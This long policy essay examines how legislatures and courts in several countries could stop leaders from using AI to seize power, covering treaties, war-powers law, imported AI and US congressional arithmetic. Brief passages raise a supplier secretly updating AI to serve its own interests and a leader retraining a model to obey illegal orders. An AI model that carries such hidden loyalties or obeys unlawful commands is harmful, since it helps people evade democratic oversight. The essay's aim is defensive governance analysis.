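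The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI treaty that comes closer than the EU's AI Act to addressing power seizures. The treaty requires governments to take measures against using AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence (Council of Europe, 2024). Its explanatory report adds "effective oversight of the executive branch" to the things governments may wish to protect (Council of Europe, 2024).

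Governments don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption", and SecurityWeek warns that in tense times a country can describe almost anything as national security. But exempt activities are still supposed to respect human rights law and the country's "democratic institutions and processes". A government that used an intelligence agency's AI to keep legislators from voting would struggle to meet that condition.

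A separate clause exempts national defence from the treaty, with no such condition. A government could therefore claim that an order for military drones to surround parliament was a defence matter, although other international law would still apply. The treaty still covers ordinary policing. A parliament could close the gap by copying the duty to protect democratic institutions into national law without either exemption.

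In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, including the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the EU had ratified it, in May. The treaty needs five ratifications, so it still needed four more, including at least three from Council of Europe members, which the EU is not. It would then take effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if the last necessary ratification came in mid-December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

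Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, suggests that some governments are slow to ratify the treaty because doing so takes a lot of domestic work. Others may be wary of its planned Conference of the Parties, which would monitor how countries carry out the treaty and could develop shared expectations, but could not punish anyone. Until they ratify, signatories must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but this duty is too general to stop a government from buying a particular AI system.

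### Germany: consent to send soldiers, or machines?

The German government needs the Bundestag's consent to send soldiers on armed operations abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court established this rule in 1994, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. The government must state the mission, area, duration and maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can approve or reject the request but not amend it, and can later recall the troops.

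The 2005 law defines a deployment by whether soldiers are involved, so a government might argue that it could send autonomous aircraft without a vote, at least if nobody operated them during the mission. That argument would probably fail if soldiers launched or supervised the aircraft from a base in Germany. In 2008, the court ruled that the Bundestag should have voted on sending German crew members aboard NATO surveillance planes over Turkey, even though the planes carried no weapons. It also said that doubtful cases should be resolved in parliament's favour. No ruling has settled whether a vote is needed for a weapon that involves no soldier after launch.

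The Bundestag could remove the doubt by extending the law to any armed system under German command. It would also need to cap the number of these systems, because a limit of 500 soldiers does not restrict how many drones they may control.

Fast operations are harder for the Bundestag to control. In 2011, the German government sent military aircraft and armed soldiers to evacuate people from Libya without asking the Bundestag. The court later held that the government could act first in an emergency and did not need approval for a mission that had already ended. An attack by autonomous weapons could end before the Bundestag could vote on it. Legislators could respond by deciding whether the government may buy certain weapons.

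A German chancellor trying to seize power would need to use force at home, where the constitution is stricter. The armed forces may fight organised, armed insurgents only if the democratic order is in danger and the police cannot cope. The government must stop if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, demands it. Opposition parties often help run those governments, so the Bundesrat could demand a stop even if the chancellor has a majority in the Bundestag. The American Insurrection Act gives Congress no such power.

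The constitution refers to "armed forces", which should make it easier to apply to machines than a rule about soldiers. Changing it takes two-thirds of the votes in both chambers. But it would not apply to armed robots belonging to the federal police, and American law has the same gap.

### Britain: few fixed limits

A British prime minister can send troops abroad without a vote in Parliament. In 2013, David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action in Syria, lost, and dropped the plan. Theresa May ordered strikes there in 2018 without asking first. Britain also has no equivalent of the Posse Comitatus Act, so limits on using troops at home come mainly from ordinary law and custom.

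In the UK, the Ministry of Defence sets its own rules for military AI, and ministers can change them without legislation. A House of Lords committee's 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Parliamentary committees can embarrass ministers but cannot change the ministry's policy themselves.

Secret work is even harder to scrutinise. The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee needs the prime minister's clearance to publish its reports. It sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian influence in October 2019, but he did not clear it before the December election, and it was not published until July 2020. If the committee found that an intelligence agency's AI was searching for opposition politicians, its report could be delayed in the same way. Parliament could set a deadline after which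 the committee may publish everything except passages that a judge agrees would endanger security.

The British Parliament's best regular opportunity to set rules for military AI is the Armed Forces Act, which it must renew every five years to keep the system of military discipline in force. This makes the Act Britain's nearest equivalent to a must-pass bill. The latest renewal was due in 2026. A future Act could require ministers to report every armed autonomous system used inside the country and to get Parliament's approval within a day.

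Britain's main emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, is much stricter than the American one. Ministers can make regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. The government usually lacks a majority in the House of Lords, so approval is not automatic. But ministers can choose a different law, as they did in 2020, when they imposed the pandemic lockdown under public health legislation that let them act first and get Parliament's approval weeks later.

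Calls for a British AI law have so far focused mostly on companies. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to set requirements for developers of the most powerful models. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, September 2026) reported on a bill that would go further and ban superintelligent AI. Bills without government support rarely pass, because ministers control most of the Commons' time.

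Any such law should state that it binds the Crown, which in this context means the government. British courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown unless its wording or purpose makes clear that it does. For this reason, the Supreme Court held in 2017 that England's smoking ban did not apply in state-run prisons. Without such a statement, a British ban on superintelligence could leave the same gap for the military as Sanders and Casar's bill.

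### Where courts are weak or coups are recent

Tunisia had a written limit on emergency rule when President Kais Saied suspended parliament in July 2021 and soldiers kept its members out. After 30 days, legislators could ask the Constitutional Court to decide whether the emergency should continue. But the court did not exist, because politicians had failed for years to agree on its judges. A legislature considering a powerful AI surveillance system should therefore appoint the members of the body that will oversee it, and fund that body, before paying the supplier.

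Court rulings also work only if the government obeys them. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, whom police had tracked down with facial recognition after he protested peacefully and alone on the Moscow metro. By then, Russia had left the Council of Europe and no longer accepted the court's authority. Where leaders can ignore rulings, limits on what the state owns are more useful than limits on how officials may use it. A police force without a citywide facial recognition network would need time and money to build one, and people would notice.

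Giving several officers the power to block a deployment protects a legislature from a president, but it could also help officers who want to overthrow the president in a country like Niger, where the presidential guard detained the elected president in 2023. Machines there would have to refuse orders to detain an elected leader as well as orders to close the legislature. Dividing control of the machines among the army, the police and a civilian body would make it harder for any one of them to use the machines in a coup.

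### AI bought from abroad

Most countries will import their most capable AI. According to the University of Birmingham, Chinese companies have supplied surveillance systems to countries including Ecuador, Zimbabwe and Serbia, where the systems helped agencies monitor opponents, activists and journalists with little parliamentary oversight. These suppliers strengthened the governments that bought from them, but a supplier, or the state that controls it, could also use imported AI against the buyer. They could collect the government's secrets, send an update that makes the AI secretly serve their interests, or switch the system off during a crisis.

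Governments have faced milder versions of these risks. In 2018, *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. Relying on American suppliers creates a similar dependence, because the US government can restrict exports, as it briefly did with Anthropic's new models.

A foreign supplier can sometimes restrain a government better than a domestic supplier can. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after journalists reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft could do this because the services ran on its own computers. If a country runs its own copy of a model, the supplier can't shut it down, but the country's leader can retrain it to obey illegal orders.

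A legislature could reduce both dangers by requiring a local copy of the model and having an independent body control changes to it. The supplier would have to submit each update to that body for testing, and the government would need its approval to alter the model. For the most sensitive work, the state could also buy from suppliers in two countries that are unlikely to act together. A small country might not have enough experts for this, but neighbouring parliaments could share a testing team. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy recommends pooling expertise through regional bodies and cites ParlAmericas, a network of legislatures in the Americas, where legislators already work together on AI.

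Exporting countries can help as well. The foundation proposes restricting exports of technology used for surveillance and oppression, and requiring companies to check how their products could affect human rights. The AI Act does little to limit such exports because it mainly covers systems sold or used in the EU. Unless export controls stopped it, a European company could build a system that the Act would ban in the EU and sell it to a police force elsewhere.

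## What stops legislatures from acting, and what if a leader ignores the law?

Export controls, like most of the options so far, require legislation. In the United States, the fiscal 2027 NDAA offered the best chance of putting rules on military AI into law, because the Senate's draft already contained several. The bill had still not passed by early December 2026, mainly for reasons unrelated to AI.

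### How the defence bill got stuck

Both armed services committees approved their versions of the defence bill in June, by 44 votes to 12 in the House and 18 to 9 in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The bill then lost most of its Democratic support. It would authorise about $1.14 trillion, some 28 per cent more than the year before, and many Democrats wanted it to end the war with Iran. On 30 June, the House voted down its leaders' terms for debating the bill. Three weeks later, it passed new terms by three votes. These also attached the SAVE Act, a Republican bill on proof of citizenship for voters, to the text going to the Senate.

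The House passed the bill 216–212 on 22 July, on roll call 278 (House Republican Cloakroom, *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of July 22, 2026*, 2026). Only six Democrats voted for it, according to Legis1. The previous year's compromise NDAA passed the House 312–112, with 115 Democrats in favour (Roll Call, 2025). That comparison exaggerates the drop in Democratic support, because negotiators usually remove the most partisan provisions before a final vote.

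The Senate had already failed to begin its own debate on 14 July, when 50 senators voted to move towards taking up the bill and 46 voted against, ten short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Committee staff started negotiating a compromise in September anyway. In mid-November, the law firm Holland & Knight still considered enactment likely in *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published by Legal 500. But Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was unsure whether Trump would sign the final bill.

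On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a step towards passing the NDAA, a farm bill and temporary government funding as one package, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). He said the text might be ready that weekend. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, so the Senate's AI provisions depended partly on a bargain over Iran and munitions. Thune did not say which AI provisions the negotiators had kept.

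Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress, and work on the NDAA would then start again under Democratic chairs, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains. The AI provisions would expire too, but Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind many of them, is in line to chair the Senate committee and could put them in the fiscal 2028 NDAA.

This would take time. Since fiscal 1977, Congress has enacted the NDAA an average of 45 days after the fiscal year starts on 1 October. At that pace, the bill would become law in mid-November 2027. The Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command ready by October, so it could finish designing the command and rewriting Directive 3000.09 before Congress had set rules for either.

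Trump could also veto the bill. He vetoed the fiscal 2021 NDAA, and Congress overrode him by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate, two days before that Congress ended. If this year's bill reached him in the last ten days of the session, not counting Sundays, he could block it by not signing it, and Congress could not override him.

### The arithmetic of the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. By 4 December, they had 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, including independents who side with them, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans are the favourites in runoffs for two Louisiana House seats on 12 December. On 23 November, Alaska certified the result of the last Senate race to be decided, but Minnesota was not due to certify its recount for one House seat until 8 December, according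 to Skinner (2026), *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*.

The table shows what those totals allow if every member votes and all the Democrats vote together.

| Action | Votes needed in the House | Votes needed in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster | — | 60 (4 short) |
| Override a veto | 290 (30 short) | 67 (11 short) |
| Impeach a president | 218 (42 to spare) | — |
| Convict and remove a president | — | 67 (11 short) |
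| Reject a nominee | — | 51 (5 to spare) |

The veto is a much bigger obstacle than the filibuster. Democrats could abolish the filibuster by simple majority, but Trump could still veto whatever they passed. To override a veto, they would need votes from a quarter of the 44 Republican senators and about a sixth of House Republicans.

Without Trump's agreement, a majority can issue subpoenas and refuse to fund an AI system. Smith wants to restore the House committee's investigations subcommittee and examine Pentagon contracts, which could include those for AI. The Senate can also reject nominees. Rosenberg and Rainey's news roundup includes a Washington Post report that Trump has asked allies who could replace Hegseth. Senators could ask any nominee for public commitments on AI before voting, though a president can often put an acting official in the job for 210 days or more.

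### Party loyalty

Republicans who break with Trump take a considerable risk, and other members of the party know it. Ten House Republicans voted to impeach him in January 2021 after his supporters attacked the Capitol. Four of them did not run again in 2022, four lost their primaries, and only two won re-election.

Legislators' loyalty to a leader weakens when the leader's policy becomes unpopular. After the election, many Republicans blamed the Iran war for their losses, and some senators became willing to restrict money for offensive operations in return for new munitions, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify*. But voters can see the price of petrol, while they might never notice an AI system that quietly ranks the president's opponents for tax audits, so legislators might lose no votes over it.

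Another law passed in the same weeks is more encouraging. The Senate voted 63–32 for a bill that speeds up infrastructure permits and limits the government's ability to revoke permits granted by earlier administrations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). Trump had strongly supported the bill, and he signed it even though it could restrict his campaign against wind power. A president may accept limits in a law that also gives him something he wants, so sponsors of AI safeguards could look for a similar trade, such as faster purchasing of military AI in exchange for independent testing.

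Democrats who expect to win the presidency in 2028 also have a reason to hesitate, since any limit they pass on the president's use of AI would soon bind a president from their own party. Starting the limits in January 2029 would make it easier for both parties to agree, because neither knows who will be president then, but the limits would not bind the current president before that date.

### Lobbying and campaign money

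In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to oppose what they regard as excessive regulation of AI. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

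The effect of this spending is hard to measure. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, so a donation followed by a friendly vote proves little. But a campaign against one legislator may persuade others not to introduce a bill, and nobody can count those cases.

Most of this money is spent to influence the duties placed on companies. Few businesses have a direct reason to pay for a campaign about limits on government AI, and after Anthropic's experience, a company that sells to the Pentagon may prefer to stay out of the argument. Opposition to such limits comes mainly from the executive branch. Its officials can offer classified briefings on the danger of losing a capability, while civil liberties groups usually cannot see the evidence. Committee staff from both parties therefore need to be able to check these claims.

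### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Congress can pre-empt state law, replacing state rules with federal ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a provision meant to halt most state regulation of AI for ten years. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to propose a federal law that would override those laws.

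Companies reasonably object to following 50 different sets of rules, and a model developed in California can cause harm in every state. If Congress replaced state laws with strong federal ones, the public might be safer. But Congress could cancel the state laws and put little in their place. Developers would then be free of laws such as California's SB 53, and state attorneys general, who don't work for the president, could no longer enforce them. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until an equivalent federal duty takes effect.

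State laws aren't enough on their own, because states generally cannot regulate how federal agencies operate, but states do control their own police forces, purchases and elections. In his order, Trump said the proposed federal law should leave states free to decide how they themselves buy and use AI, and legislators who favour pre-emption could hold him to that.

### China, speed and competing worries

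Fear of losing to China makes any restriction on AI look risky. Vice-President Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Competition with China is some reason to oppose a pause in frontier AI development or slow approvals for weapons in the Pacific. But it is very little reason to oppose a ban on using AI to track American legislators, because such tracking would not help the United States compete.

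A more general problem is that lawmaking is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out the following year, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while still negotiating the text. The rules for high-risk facial recognition will now apply only from December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. In the United States, none of the 12 annual spending bills for fiscal 2027 had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. By contrast, Trump needed only his own signature to replace his predecessor's entire memorandum on military AI.

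Delay in Congress can hold back the executive too. Under the temporary funding law that runs to 11 December, the Pentagon generally can't start programmes planned for fiscal 2027. It also requested $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, its drive to buy drones in large numbers, and most or part of that money depends on a separate budget bill that Congress has not passed. But existing programmes continue, and by the end of September the Pentagon had committed $148.5 billion of the $152.4 billion it received under a 2025 law. Legislators can make their rules last longer by describing conduct instead of technology. For example, a ban on detaining legislators would still apply after a company releases a new AI model.

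Legislators also have priorities other than AI power seizures. House Democrats plan to spend their first 100 days on the cost of living, and to investigate how Trump and his family have become richer since he returned to office, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. Voters who worry about AI mostly worry about other dangers, and a law meant to stop runaway systems might even make a power seizure easier, as the AI Kill Switch Act could. Still, logs, outside testing and incident reports help with both dangers. A legislator who can't find support for a bill on power seizures may be able to add a few words addressing them to a safety bill that already has support.

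### Does existing law suffice?

Some people think new AI laws are unnecessary because existing laws already cover the harms. In 1996, Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, compared a special law for cyberspace to a "law of the horse". People sell horses, race them and get kicked by them, but he argued that courts handle these cases better with general rules on contracts and injuries than with separate horse laws. By the same reasoning, murder, unlawful detention and election fraud are crimes whether the culprit uses a rifle or an AI agent. During the Pentagon's argument with Anthropic, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as already illegal.

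New laws can also do harm. A list of forbidden uses may encourage government lawyers to argue that everything else is allowed, and a definition written for current AI systems may fit future ones poorly. Legislators who don't understand a technology may give an official broad powers over it and trust that official to use them well.

Existing law has gaps, however. Parnell's assurance may not cover purchases through the data broker loophole, and the limits on using soldiers as police may not apply to robots. Even where the law is clear, it often depends on people refusing illegal orders, as it did in South Korea, and machines might not refuse them.

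### When the executive breaks the law

Leaders are more likely to have a lawyer explain why a law doesn't apply than to announce that they are ignoring it. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that American air operations in Libya were not "hostilities", and so could continue past a 60-day legal limit without a vote in Congress. The current proposal to stop funding "offensive" operations against Iran contains exceptions for self-defence, and a president could try to describe almost any strike as defensive. Chris Coons, who wrote the military AI bill with Reed, told Bloomberg that the president's constitutional powers make such limits difficult to enforce. Limits on military AI would be difficult to enforce for the same reason.

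Legislators usually can't take the president to court just because they think he has broken the law. In 1997, in Raines v. Byrd, the Supreme Court held that six members of Congress lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because they had suffered no personal injury. A whole chamber has a better chance. In 2020, an appeals court let the House sue over money for Trump's border wall, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the dispute ended. A chamber can sue only if its majority wants to, so lawsuits are of little use when the president's party controls both chambers.

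People can sue when the government harms them, but they may not know about the harm. In 2013, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that anyone was monitoring them. Congress could require agencies to tell people, after a delay, that an AI system had profiled them, and could give those people an explicit right to sue. The new permitting law gives a similar right to companies that think officials have discriminated against their projects.

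Even a winning case can take too long. In April 2019, a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, and the Trump administration told him not to appear. He did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. Congress can hold a person who defies a subpoena in contempt, but it relies on the Justice Department to prosecute. In 2012, the department declined to prosecute its own head, Attorney General Eric Holder. Ten years later, it prosecuted Steve Bannon, an ally of the previous president, and he went to prison.

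Judges can act within hours, but officials may not comply. On 15 March 2025, Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to turn back planes taking Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador, but the planes flew on. The administration argued that only the judge's later written order counted and that the planes had already left American airspace. Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in contempt, but appeals judges halted his inquiry more than once. The marshals who enforce court orders work for the Justice Department. A judge can appoint a private lawyer to prosecute someone for contempt, but the president can pardon anyone convicted, as Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017.

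Prosecution by a later government may be a stronger deterrent. Most federal crimes can be prosecuted for five years, so someone who helps a president break the law in the final year of a term could be charged at any time during the next term. Congress could extend the limit for crimes against elections or the legislature. Presidential immunity would still protect the president for many official acts, and the president could protect everyone else from federal charges by pardoning them on the last day in office.

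Impeachment avoids the prosecutors and judges, but it needs much broader agreement. House Democrats will have enough votes to impeach Trump without any Republicans, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has not ruled it out. Conviction would need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators. In February 2021, seven voted to convict him over the attack on the Capitol, the most senators ever to vote to convict a president of their own party. The vote was 57–43, ten short of the 67 needed.

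That trial ended 38 days after the attack, when Trump was already out of office. An impeached American president keeps every power, including command of the armed forces, until the Senate convicts, whereas Yoon lost his powers on the day the National Assembly impeached him. The American constitution's 25th Amendment allows the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet to remove a president's powers immediately. But if the president objects, they need two-thirds of both chambers, which is harder to get than impeachment and conviction.

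### Safeguards that work before anyone goes to court

A leader can break a rule that depends on enforcement before anyone enforces it. If a statute only forbids tracking legislators with AI, a president can start the tracking at once, and opponents then have to discover it, find someone with standing to sue, win the case and get officials to obey the judgment. If the government's AI has been built to refuse, the president has to get it retrained first, which takes time and gives the people involved a chance to object.

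Dividing power among institutions has a similar effect, as Alaska's Senate election showed. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, was running against the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, and another candidate with the same name. The New York Times reported allegations, which Peltola denied, that her campaign had helped recruit the second Sullivan to confuse voters. WPXI's *Democrat Mary Peltola wins US Senate race in Alaska* (2026) reports that the Justice Department then sued to block certification of the result if the incumbent lost, and that Trump said he had ordered the lawsuit.

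A federal judge dismissed the case, and the department appealed. The state's Republican governor said he wasn't sure that Peltola would take her seat. But Alaskan law puts the lieutenant governor, also a Republican, in charge of elections, and she gave no public sign of sharing his doubts. The state certified the result on 23 November (KYUK, *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting the clock for challenges and recounts*, 2026).

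Peltola's winning margin of about 12,500 votes helped. It was more than two and a half times the number of votes the second Sullivan received, and the Justice Department asked the appeals court to drop its case. A closer result would have been a harder test. Even so, neither the president nor the governor could stop the certification with an order, because certifying the result was someone else's job.

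Officials with independent powers can abuse them too. In June 2022, the commissioners of Otero County in New Mexico refused to certify a primary election because they distrusted the voting machines, though they had no evidence of a problem. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify it, and they complied within days. Dividing power works best when each institution can block a seizure but another can quickly overrule an unjustified refusal.

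AI could weaken this protection without any change in the law. If a state election office, a court and a police force all relied on the same AI system, whoever controlled that system could influence all three. To prevent this, legislatures would have to keep the institutions' AI systems separate, as well as the institutions themselves.
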